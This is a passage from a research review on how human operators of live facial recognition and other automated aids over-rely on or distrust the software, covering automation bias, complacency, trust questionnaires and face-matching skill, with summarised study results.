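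The first kind of mistake, an error of omission, corresponds to over-reliance, and the second, an error of commission, corresponds to over-compliance. When an operator is judging faces, the error of commission is the one that leads to a wrongful stop. Skitka and colleagues tested students on a crude simulator in the 1990s, so their percentages are not estimates for trained police. But the experiment shows that access to perfect evidence does not protect people from mistakes if they don't consult it.

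### One account of both

Researchers first studied complacency and automation bias separately, the former in monitoring and the latter in the use of decision aids. Parasuraman and Manzey brought them together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), arguing that they are overlapping results of how operators divide their attention. An operator with several tasks takes attention away from whatever the machine appears to be handling. The operator then misses the machine's silent failures and follows its wrong recommendations without checking the evidence.

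In their account, the habit grows because each time an operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems safer. A visible failure can interrupt this process, but such failures are rare in a reliable system. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, experts are as susceptible as beginners, and neither simple practice nor instructions to be careful prevents the problem.

Looking at the evidence isn't always enough either. Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who examined information that contradicted an aid and followed the aid anyway. They consider this a failure of attention, in which people look at the information without taking it in. But these people may have noticed the contradiction and believed the machine anyway. The difference matters in a police van, because fewer distractions and more time would help an operator who isn't taking in the evidence, while one who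 believes the software could study both faces for a full minute and still see mainly the resemblance it had reported.

### After too many false alarms

People who receive many false alarms begin to respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. In a simulated drone-control task, Dixon and Wickens found that people complied less with automated alerts when many of them were false. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton varied the share of true alarms from 25% to 75% and found that most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as were true. This is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike, because it means ignoring a fixed share of real emergencies at random.

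The same kind of adjustment, rather than fatigue, may explain part of the vigilance decrement. Craig (1978) analysed 30 published studies and found that people tend to begin a watch by reporting more targets than there are, then cut back until their reports match the true rate.

The same operator can come to doubt alerts or accept them too readily, depending on what share are false. Operators had good reason to doubt alerts from London's older software, whose matches were mostly false, but now that few alerts are false, they have good reason to accept them. Better software therefore solves the cry-wolf problem but creates the conditions for complacency. Raising or lowering the alert threshold also shifts operators between distrust and complacency.

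Operators' trust also depends on the kind of mistake a system makes. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, cite two earlier findings that seem to conflict. Madhavan and colleagues found that people trusted and relied on an aid less when it made mistakes on easy cases, even if it did perfectly on hard ones. But in a baggage-screening experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, people detected more threats when the system's false alarms concerned objects that looked nothing like a threat. Both could be true, because an obvious mistake lowers people's opinion of the system, which may keep them looking for themselves. A false face match that any officer can see through might help in the same way, whereas an operator learns nothing from a convincing lookalike unless someone later discovers the error.

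False alarms do not always make people stop responding to alerts. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues examined 495 real-world warnings of possible mid-air conflicts, 47% of which were false. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts responded less often to true ones. Controllers watch the aircraft themselves and often know about a conflict before the warning sounds, so they have less need to decide whether to believe it.

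### Tired operators who kept rejecting

Smith and colleagues studied a task unusually close to reviewing surveillance alerts. They tested 36 members of the US military trained to search sonar images of the seabed for dangerous objects. Software circled possible targets, and the participants clicked to accept or reject each one. They worked four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. Every session had these automated cues except one of the first two.

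| Session with cues | True cues accepted (H) | False cues accepted (F) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (7 a.m. or 6 p.m.) | 78% | 27% | 3.40 |
| After midnight | 83% | 21% | 3.20 |
| 7 a.m. the next day | 81% | 23% | 2.91 |

Tiredness did not make these operators accept cues more readily or dismiss more of them. On average, d′ was roughly 1.4 in the first session and 1.6 in the last, with a criterion close to zero both times. Their trust still fell, so how operators feel about a system may not predict how they will use it. They also became more confident in their mistaken detections, from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in correct ones stayed the same. An operator's confidence is therefore a poorer guide to whether an alert is true when the operator is tired.

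The experiment can't show whether the software helped tired people, because nobody worked without cues while exhausted. When participants were alert, they found about 79% of the main targets with or without the software. Smith and colleagues attribute the fall in trust mainly to fatigue, but by the final session participants had also spent hours with a system that kept circling the wrong things, and this alone could have lowered their trust.

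These operators rejected roughly three in four false cues, far more than one would expect from complacent operators. They were professionally trained, had practised rejecting cues regularly, and had only the search to do. But they also rejected about one in five true cues. If London's operators had judged the 2,077 alerts of 2024–25 as participants judged cues in the final session, they would have rejected about eight of the ten false alerts and about 400 true ones.

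### Call workers and civil servants

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes in real work comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of suspected abuse or neglect needs investigation. Since 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

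The workers' decisions changed once the tool came into use, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they did not see the correct score, and even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. The wrong scores came from an accidental fault, not an experiment, so those cases may have differed from the others in ways the records don't capture. Still, the result doesn't fit simple automation bias, which would have led workers to follow wrong scores as readily as right ones.

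Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) also tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs after reading a prediction of how well each teacher would perform. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were not more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments (605, 904 and 1,345 participants).

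In the second experiment, people followed a negative prediction more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It did not appear in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

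If selective adherence carried over to facial recognition, it would be worse than uniform leniency. An operator might quickly accept an alert when the person fitted their idea of a criminal, but examine it closely when the person seemed an unlikely suspect. Some systems show the alleged offence beside the two faces, which could encourage stereotyping. The operator's overall F could look acceptable even while people from one group faced most of the wrongful stops.

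### What might reconcile the findings

The Dutch experiments conflict less with the older work than they appear to, partly because the researchers compared different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a person, while Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none. The Dutch results therefore show that people did not favour the algorithm, but not how much people rely on advice of any kind. The Dutch participants also read a short scenario without having seen a run of correct predictions, and they had no second task, so the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found had little chance to develop.

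The call workers are harder to explain, because they used their tool every day and had plenty of other work. One difference is that they took in other evidence as part of the job. They heard the caller's account and could look through the family's records, so a wrong score could conflict with a view they had already begun to form. Air traffic controllers are in a similar position. Skitka's students had even better evidence, but they had to look for it while they were busy, and the computer's prompts gave them a reason not to.

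A wrong score may also be easier to notice than a wrong face match. If a caller describes a child in serious danger and the screen shows a low score, the worker has reason to question it. An operator of live facial recognition usually first sees the passer-by when the alert appears, beside the photograph the software has matched to them. The operator is unlikely to know anything that contradicts the match, and a false alert appears only because the two faces are similar.

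Operators of accurate live facial recognition are likely to lean towards accepting alerts, because false ones are rare, the software performs steadily, and the operator has no prior view of the person. But the workload is light, with about ten alerts per deployment and only two pictures to compare for each. Parasuraman's participants did well when monitoring was their only task, so how well operators check alerts may depend largely on what else they are doing when one arrives, and on whether they are bored.

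## How much do operators differ in trust, and can it be predicted?

Two operators can use the same software, see the same run of correct alerts and still respond differently to the next one. If a police force could predict which recruits would check alerts before accepting them, it could choose its operators on that basis. Whether it can predict this depends on why operators differ.

*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes a common way to divide trust in automation by its source. *Dispositional trust* comes from the person's personality, background and attitudes. It includes trust propensity, which is supposed to change little over time. *Learned trust* comes from the system, including how it has behaved so far and how well the operator understands it. *Situational trust* depends on circumstances, such as how hard the task is and how much else the operator has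 to do.

An operator may accept a doubtful match because she has always trusted machines, because the software was right the last 200 times, or because she is answering the radio while she compares the faces. A questionnaire at recruitment might reveal a general tendency to trust machines, but it could not predict the software's record or how busy she would be. Time pressure alone makes people rely more on the software's answer, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*.

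Balfe and colleagues cite earlier work in which the people most inclined to trust automation lost the most trust when it failed. An operator who starts out trusting the system could therefore become suspicious of it after one false alert leads to an embarrassing stop.

### Asking people about machines

Psychologists usually measure trust propensity by asking people how much they agree with general statements. One questionnaire has six statements, rated from 1 to 5, including "For the most part, I distrust machines" and one about trusting machines until there is a reason to doubt them.

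*Complacency potential* is a person's tendency to check automation less than they should. For 25 years, most researchers measured it with a scale that is largely about trust. A person could agree with one of its statements, "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller," and still check that the machine counted the money correctly.

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation when busy, and asked 475 people online to rate how much they agreed. The answers fell into two largely unrelated groups. People mostly agreed with the statements about handing work over to automation. "Automation should be used to ease people's workload" scored an average of 4.2 out of 5. Opinions varied more on the statements about monitoring. "Constantly monitoring an automated system's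 performance is a waste of time" averaged 2.8, with a standard deviation of about 1, so people were divided on it.

Merritt and colleagues then asked the same people to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot of a full passenger jet, and to say how often they would check on the automation, from never to constantly. People who thought monitoring was a waste of time said they would check less often. The correlation was −0.38, so the monitoring scale accounted for about 14% of the variation in answers. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite direction, but only this one fits the wording of the statements.) Trust propensity had a correlation of −0.15, accounting for about 2% of the variation, and the older complacency scale predicted the answers no better than chance.

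The study measured intentions. Nobody in it monitored anything, so it doesn't show how well the revised scale predicts behaviour. Even the 14% figure is probably too high, because participants answered nearly the same question on the scale and about the imagined situations, a few minutes apart. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale with eye tracking, or by timing how long people take to notice a failure.

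Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, did compare attitudes with behaviour, using a different questionnaire on trust propensity. They had 17 serving US Army aviators run four simulated tasks at once, any of which could be handed to automation. Aviators with a more trusting disposition reported more trust in this particular automation, but neither kind of trust predicted how long they left it switched on, how often they handed it a task, or whether they followed its prompts. The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busy. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, so its reliability seems to have mattered little over such short trials.

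With only 17 people, a simple correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of disposition. Its result is consistent with other evidence, though. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which trust propensity did not predict whether people relied on AI assistance. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews research on whether people who trust automation more also use it more, and describes the average correlation as "quite low".

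Two recent studies of AI advice suggest that it matters what the questions are about. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who thought highly of generative AI asked for its advice more often. But their opinion of AI, age and education barely predicted whether they followed the advice once they had it. Frequent users followed it slightly more (a correlation of 0.16). Operators of live facial recognition receive alerts without asking for them, so the behaviour that general attitudes did predict, asking for advice, doesn't arise.

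Trust in the particular system was a better predictor in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where it correlated with following the system's advice at 0.425. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A police force could not ask about this trust at a job interview, because the applicant would not yet have used the software.

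### How trust moves when the system is wrong

A single questionnaire can't show whether a person's trust recovers after the system makes a mistake. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, measured each participant's trust 100 times in about half an hour. The 130 participants, aged 23 on average, simulated a drone surveillance mission. In each ten-second trial, they used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a target while also looking for a person in four photographs. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear", and was right 62–70% of the time. Participants could accept its answer or look away from the circle and switch screens to check the photographs. After each trial, they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

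Chung and Yang compared these ratings with a simple model in which trust is a running tally of good and bad experiences:

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

α stands for good experiences and β for bad ones. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Someone with an α of 20 and a β of 10 has a trust of 0.67. A failure that adds 1 to β lowers trust to 0.65, and one that adds 5 lowers it to 0.57. As the totals grow, each event changes trust less. Chung and Yang estimated the starting α and β and the two fixed amounts separately for each person. They then sorted people by their average trust and by how far their ratings strayed from the model.

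| Group | People | Followed the detector without checking | Checked the photographs | Joystick score (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 42% | 51% | 695 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 18% | 78% | 562 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 40% | 54% | 712 |

The *Bayesian decision makers'* trust rose and fell much as the tally predicted. *Disbelievers* trusted the detector little throughout, and on average they weighed a failure about 15 times as heavily as a success. *Oscillators'* trust swung far more than the detector's record could explain.

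Disbelievers checked the most, and their performance on the joystick task suffered as a result. They did not score significantly better at finding people, perhaps because the scoring also rewarded speed and checking takes time. Behavior also varied widely within groups. Among the Bayesian decision makers, the share of trials in which people followed the detector without checking had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, more than the 24-point gap between their average and that of the disbelievers. A person's group therefore only roughly predicts how often they will check.

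Before the experiment, participants filled in questionnaires covering 28 personal characteristics, seven of which differed between the groups. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, positive mood, intellect (having wide interests and a lively imagination) and "masculinity" (here, a belief in distinct roles for men and women). Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and scored lower on performance expectancy (the belief that such systems would improve their work) and high expectations (the belief that automation is nearly perfect). Trust propensity, the most obvious candidate, did not differ significantly.

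Testing 28 characteristics would produce one or two such differences by chance. Seven is more than that, so some are probably real, but it is hard to say which. None of the seven passes a standard correction for running 28 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.002, because the lowest was 0.008.

Chung and Yang also used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that assigns each person to a group. It was right 70% of the time. Calling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been just as accurate, since 91 of the 130 participants (70%) were in that group.

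The tree correctly identified 88% of the disbelievers and all of the oscillators, the people a force might most want to know about. But those figures match 22 of the 25 disbelievers and all 14 oscillators in the whole sample. The tree was supposed to be tested on 26 people whose answers had not been used to build it, and no whole number out of 26 gives the reported accuracy of 70.0%. The results therefore probably include people whose answers were used to build the tree. If so, it also mislabelled 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers, and these 36 made up about half of the people it classed as disbelievers or oscillators.

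The evidence for the three groups looks stronger than the evidence that an operator's group can be predicted. Two earlier studies found the same patterns with automation that was right 70–90% of the time. But all of these systems made mistakes far more often than London's software does. An operator there might go weeks without an event that would distinguish a disbeliever from anyone else.

### Signallers who stepped in and signallers who didn't

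Balfe and colleagues studied railway signallers who had worked with one automated system for years. On parts of the British railway, software called Automatic Route Setting sets the route for each timetabled train and determines which goes first when trains run late. Signallers watch the software but can't see what it is about to do. They can set a route themselves or block the software from a stretch of track.

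A researcher sat beside each of 21 signallers from 4:30 to 6 p.m. and recorded what he was doing every five seconds. The signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of the system, worked at eight workstations in four control centres. Traffic at any one workstation should have been almost identical from one observation to the next, yet the men behaved very differently. Across the study, they spent between 16% and 73% of the time purely monitoring, between 1% and 19% intervening, and between 4% and 66% in quiet time, which included chatting, reading the paper and making tea.

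Afterwards, the signallers rated 19 statements about the software. Balfe and colleagues grouped the men by whether they intervened more or less than others at the same workstation, then compared the two groups' answers. The men who intervened less were more likely to agree that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more overall. Of the six statements about reliability and competence, the groups differed on only one, "I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to". Everyone agreed that the software did well on a normal day, so its basic competence could hardly explain why some men overrode it more than others.

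None of the statements distinguished the signallers who monitored a lot from those who monitored little. This matters for surveillance, where the worry is operators who don't look. A signaller's opinion of the software was related to whether he overrode it but, as far as this study could tell, not to how closely he watched it.

After exclusions, the comparison on interventions involved only eight men who intervened little and five who intervened often. Comparing 19 statements across three kinds of behaviour would produce about three differences by chance, and Balfe and colleagues found nine. The study also measured how well the men felt they understood the software, not how well they actually understood it. A signaller's feeling that he understands the software may be a result of rarely overriding it, rather than the reason he rarely does. Nobody judged whether the interventions were wise,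 so the men who intervened most may have been preventing delays.

If understanding does drive the difference, that is encouraging because a police force can teach people how a system works but can't easily change their personalities. But operators of live facial recognition have less to go on than signallers. A signaller can compare the software's choice with the timetable, while a facial recognition operator gets a similarity score with no reasons for it.

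### Trust in the machine against confidence in oneself

An old idea in the field is that people follow a system when they trust it more than their own judgement, and otherwise do the job by hand. This would work well if people judged both themselves and the system accurately, because the better judge would always decide, but it would fail if they overrated themselves or misjudged the system.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested the idea on 80 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors, judging from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. They first worked alone and rated their confidence. Then they trained with an alarm system, rated their trust in it, and judged 200 more products with its help. Half of the students had a system that was better at the task than they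 were, and half had one that was worse. Within each half, some learned after every decision whether they had been right, and the others did not. (Everyone had this feedback during training.)

The table gives sensitivity (d′) for each arrangement.

| System | Student alone | System alone | Together, no feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the student | 1.79 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.48 |
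| Worse than the student | 1.79 | 1.05 | 1.60 | 1.61 |

Students with the worse system trusted it less than they trusted themselves, so by the rule they should have ignored it. They still followed it some of the time and did worse than they had alone. Students with the better system trusted it about as much as themselves, although it was far more accurate. Without feedback, they did not do significantly better than they had alone. Feedback helped students with the better system perform nearly as well as the system itself, but it did not help students with the worse system, who kept following bad advice.

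Trust after training had a correlation of 0.31 with reliance on the system's all-clears, but no significant correlation with compliance. Confidence was unrelated to both reliance and compliance. The result is hard to apply to face alerts, where operators only decide whether to comply. The 0.31 was also calculated across students who used different systems. Those with the better system trusted it more and relied on it more, which would produce a correlation even if trust and reliance were unrelated among students using the same system.

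Feedback changed what students did but not their ratings of how much they trusted the system, although the paper's abstract lists a rise in trust. Wiczorek and Meyer came to doubt that students were weighing trust against confidence. They suggest that people treat an alarm system as a teammate, taking some of its advice out of something like courtesy and making some decisions themselves because the job is theirs. An operator hired to review alerts might also want to contribute, even when the software rarely needs correcting.

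The idea has had more success when researchers subtract each person's self-confidence from their trust in the system. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, linked this difference to the use of automation in three experiments, with tasks such as managing a warehouse and spotting hostile ships. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, applied the same measure to face matching. They had 160 Americans decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with answers from a simulated recognition system that was right 95% of the time. The more people's trust in the system exceeded their self-confidence, the more of their earlier errors they eliminated with its help (a correlation of 0.32).

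This was mostly because they deferred to a system that was more accurate than they were. Before using it, 130 participants said they trusted it to help and 30 said they didn't. Each person saw two pairs that the system got wrong, one false match and one missed match. The trusting group judged 53% of these pairs correctly and the distrustful group 67%. When people saw the same kind of pair without the system's answer, both groups got about 78% right. So the wrong answers misled both groups, but the distrustful group less. The gap between the groups was barely significant, and Carragher and colleagues had not planned the comparison, but accuracy on the system's errors matters most to someone facing a wrongful stop.

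Participants' confidence in their ability to match faces was almost unrelated to how well they did it, so an operator's confidence in her own judgment may not be a good reason to overrule the software.

### Could a force choose operators by questionnaire?

Correlations are hard to picture, so suppose a force has two applicants and picks the one with the better score. If scores and behaviour both follow bell curves, the chance that this applicant also behaves better is

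0.5 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the size of the correlation and the angle is in radians. A useless questionnaire gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and a perfect one gives 100%.

| Measure | What it was related to | r | Chance of picking the right applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust propensity (Merritt and colleagues) | Intended monitoring | 0.15 | 55% |
| Revised monitoring scale (Merritt and colleagues) | Intended monitoring | 0.38 | 62% |
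| Trust after training (Wiczorek and Meyer) | Reliance | 0.31 | 60% |
| Trust minus self-confidence (Carragher and colleagues) | Improvement with the system's help | 0.32 | 60% |
| Trust in the system (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*) | Following advice | 0.425 | 64% |

Even the best of these measures would choose wrongly more than a third of the time, and the table overstates their usefulness. Only the two measures from Merritt and colleagues could be used on someone who had never seen the software, and they predict only what people say they would do. Job applicants would also have a reason to shade their answers, and they could easily guess how a future camera operator should respond to the claim that monitoring is a waste of time.

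Selection would also require people to stay much the same from week to week. Trust in a particular system is not that stable. Of the 30 people who distrusted Carragher's system at the start, 14 said after 40 pairs of faces that they trusted it had helped them. There is less evidence on behaviour. Balfe and colleagues happened to observe three signallers twice. One man divided his time almost identically both times. Another man's behaviour changed when there was disruption on the line. The third intervened at very different rates on two days at the same workstation, although everything ran smoothly both times, and the researchers could not explain why. Three men are too few to generalise from, but if the third is typical, a single observation of an operator would be a poor guide to the next shift.

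Most of the larger samples consist of students or people recruited online, who had used the system for less than an hour and risked nothing by trusting it. The signallers and aviators were professionals, but the two studies included only 38 of them in total. Questionnaires might predict even less within a police force, because officers who apply for this work may resemble one another more than members of the public do, and scores predict less when they vary less.

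It is also unclear what a force should select for. In the face-matching experiment, the trusting participants were more accurate overall with the system's help, but the distrustful ones caught more of its mistakes. A force that hired only sceptics would get operators who apply a stricter criterion but are not necessarily more skilled.

Participants in Carragher's experiment all used the same 95% accurate system, but their scores ranged from 60% to 100%. Nearly half matched or beat the system, and 15 of the 160 made no mistakes. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, AI help affected 140 radiologists in different ways, and years of experience did not reliably predict who would benefit.

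The differences are large enough to matter, but the questionnaires don't capture them well. A force could instead measure checking directly, for instance by recording how often and for how long an operator looks at the watchlist photograph. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes gaze as one of the more direct signs of trust, since people who trust a system tend to look at it less. Or the force could test applicants on the task itself. Carragher's participants judged 80 pairs of faces and answered all the questions in about 16 minutes. But each participant saw the system make only two mistakes, so a test meant to find people who catch false matches would need many more mistakes.

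## Do skill and experience protect against the system's mistakes?

A police force could test applicants on comparing faces, but this would help only if people who are good at it are also good at catching the software's mistakes. Scores vary widely on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which asks whether two photographs show the same person. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) cites an average score of 81% and individual scores from 51% to 100%, where guessing would give 50%.

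### Comparing strangers

The average may seem low, since we easily recognise our friends, even in a poor photograph. We can do that because we have seen their faces thousands of times, from many angles and in different lights. With a stranger, we have only the two pictures. If the nose looks wider in one of them, we can't tell whether the cause is the lens, the lighting, ten years of ageing or a different person.

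*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* distinguishes between recognising a known person from memory and comparing two faces directly, which rely on different mental processes. An officer who is good at recognising local burglars may therefore be no better than average at judging an alert.

Doing the job doesn't guarantee skill either. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and they did no better than students at comparing pictures. Individual officers' scores ranged from 57% to 95%, according to Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*.

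An engagement officer in the street similarly compares a watchlist photograph with the person in front of them. Seeing someone in person evidently doesn't prevent mistakes, though the officer can also ask for a name and documents.

### Lookalikes chosen by software

False alerts are likely to be harder to judge than most test pairs, because the software searches so many faces for a resemblance. The Metropolitan Police's figures for 2024–25 imply that its cameras scanned about three million faces. If the software compared each one with a watchlist of 17,000 people, it made about 50 billion comparisons, nearly all between two different people. The ten false alerts came from the few pairs it scored as most alike.

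In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how well people cope with the lookalikes that such software finds. Their experiment used the software that helps Australian passport staff catch people applying for a second passport under another name. It compares the applicant's photograph with more than a million others and displays the most similar ones, and a reviewer decides whether any of them shows the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to review each list of eight faces. Half of the lists included another photograph of the applicant, which for adults was taken almost ten years earlier on average.

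| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff, who check about 60 of these lists a day in their jobs. But that person would never have caught a fraud.

The examiners investigate suspected fraud and spend much of the day studying faces in detail. They overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else did, but they picked the wrong person far less often. White and colleagues suggest that the examiners' expertise lies in noticing differences between faces, which is what an operator needs to reject a false alert. The study included only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. It also can't show whether training made them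 good at the task or people already good at it stayed in the job.

The age of the photographs made the task harder, but it doesn't fully explain the low scores, because people also made many errors when the list contained no older photograph of the applicant. White and colleagues think the software found more convincing lookalikes than researchers do when they assemble a line-up by hand. Consistent with this, participants did slightly better with non-white applicants (52%) than with white ones (48%), perhaps because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, which gave the software more white lookalikes to choose from.

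In live facial recognition, a longer watchlist produces more false alerts, but they become closer lookalikes only if the force also raises the threshold.

Some people do well even with difficult faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, judged 76% of candidate lists correctly, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. On a difficult test with pairs of pictures, super-recognisers scored 97%, examiners 90% and students 82%. The differences between super-recognisers and examiners were not statistically significant.

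Faces that look alike to software don't always look alike to people. Carragher and Hancock compared a modern neural network's similarity scores with how often people judged the same pairs correctly. When a pair showed two different people, a higher score was only weakly associated with lower human accuracy (a correlation of −0.27). Some pairs scored fairly close to the network's threshold, yet more than 90% of people judged them correctly. An attentive operator should therefore find some false alerts easy to reject. Howard and colleagues suggest designing software so that its errors are easy for people to spot.

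### Knowing the software's answer

An operator of live facial recognition always knows what the software has concluded when comparing two faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, provided early evidence of how this affects people. They showed participants pairs of faces labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved", and the labels supposedly came from a recognition system. The labels were right for 60% of the pairs and wrong for 20%. People were generally less accurate when the label was wrong than when it was "unresolved", so they found it harder to overrule a mistake than to judge the faces on their own.

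Fysh and Bindemann thought the labels might have drawn attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this idea with 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343. Each person compared 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit. Some saw only the faces, while others also read a verdict that was said to come from a computer or another person and was right half the time.

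| Verdict shown | True matches accepted (H) | False matches accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

A false alert is in effect a wrong "same person" verdict. In this experiment, that verdict led people to accept six more false matches in every 100 than they did with no verdict. Howard and colleagues conclude that the verdicts changed people's criterion (how readily they accept a match) but not their sensitivity (how well they tell faces apart). Sensitivity as measured by d′ was lowest of the three conditions for "same person", so a small loss is possible, but a measure that used participants' full range of answers barely changed. If the conclusion is right, skill may offer limited protection, because someone who is good at telling faces apart can still become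 too willing to accept a match.

Whether the verdict came from a computer or a person made almost no difference, although more participants said they distrusted other people's judgement (18%) than a computer's (8%). An officer in the street who hears that the operator has accepted a match may therefore be swayed by that decision as much as the operator was by the software's result.

The verdicts in Howard's experiment were no better than chance, so modern software, which is nearly always right, may influence people more. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's verdict affected people's judgements more when the faces were masked. Operators might similarly rely more on the software when a scarf or poor light hides part of a face, which is also when the software has less information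 to use.

Information shown beside a photograph can change how much the person in it seems to resemble someone else. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a picture of a criminal with three candidates whom software had supposedly found. Each candidate came with a confidence score in one task and biographical information in the other. Although these details were randomly assigned, participants thought the candidate with the high score or the incriminating information looked most like the criminal. They also misidentified candidates with incriminating information most often. An alleged offence displayed with an alert could have the same effect.

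### Worse together than the software alone

Carragher and Hancock tested people with much more accurate software. Participants in Britain judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with a verdict below each pair. The verdicts came from a real neural network, which had judged every pair correctly. The researchers reversed its answer for a few of the pairs closest to its threshold to give participants some mistakes to catch.

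In the first experiment, the software's verdicts were right 97.6% of the time, and participants knew this. Accuracy among the 53 people who saw the verdicts rose from 75.5% to 83.5%, but they would have done much better by accepting every verdict. On average, they got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the software got two wrong. Even if they followed the software on both of those pairs, they made the other 12 or so mistakes by overruling it when it was right.

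They didn't make up for this by catching the software's errors. When it wrongly labelled two different people "same", participants' accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than when other participants had judged the same faces alone. In a group that never saw any verdicts, accuracy on these pairs fell by only three points between the two halves of the test. (Just two pairs produced these figures, so they are rough.)

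Four more experiments looked at what might help or harm people's use of the software:

- Showing a similarity score with each verdict made no significant difference to how much people improved.
- Keeping the software's accuracy secret made no significant difference either.
- Software that was right only 55% of the time neither helped nor harmed people, even when they didn't know how poor it was.
- When the software's mistakes were on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly on their own, participants still often failed to correct them.

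The last result is the most worrying for a force that hopes to rely on skill. Most participants could tell these faces apart, but many did not use that ability after the software gave the wrong answer.

Good matchers did not benefit noticeably more or less than poor ones. In the first experiment, the correlation between people's d′ when working alone and their improvement with help was −0.11, which was not significant. The better matchers therefore generally stayed ahead, and the published averages and spreads imply a correlation of about 0.6 between d′ alone and d′ with help. The gaps between people also widened, with the standard deviation of d′ rising from 0.62 to 0.91, even though everyone had the same accurate software.

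Carragher and colleagues found a weaker correlation, 0.37, between their 160 participants' scores alone and with the software's help. The average score was 82% alone and 91% with help. The worst matchers improved the most, but they had more room to improve, and some had probably just been unlucky in the first half, when they worked alone. Three people made no mistakes alone, then made one, two and three mistakes with help. The software was wrong only twice, so the person who made three mistakes must have overruled it at least once when it was right.

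Of two applicants, the one with the better unaided score would also do better with the software 62% to 70% of the time, according to the formula used earlier for questionnaires. The range for questionnaires was 55% to 64%. But most of an aided score comes from accepting the software's correct verdicts. Because the software made so few mistakes, we can learn little from these scores about whether a better matcher would stop more false alerts.

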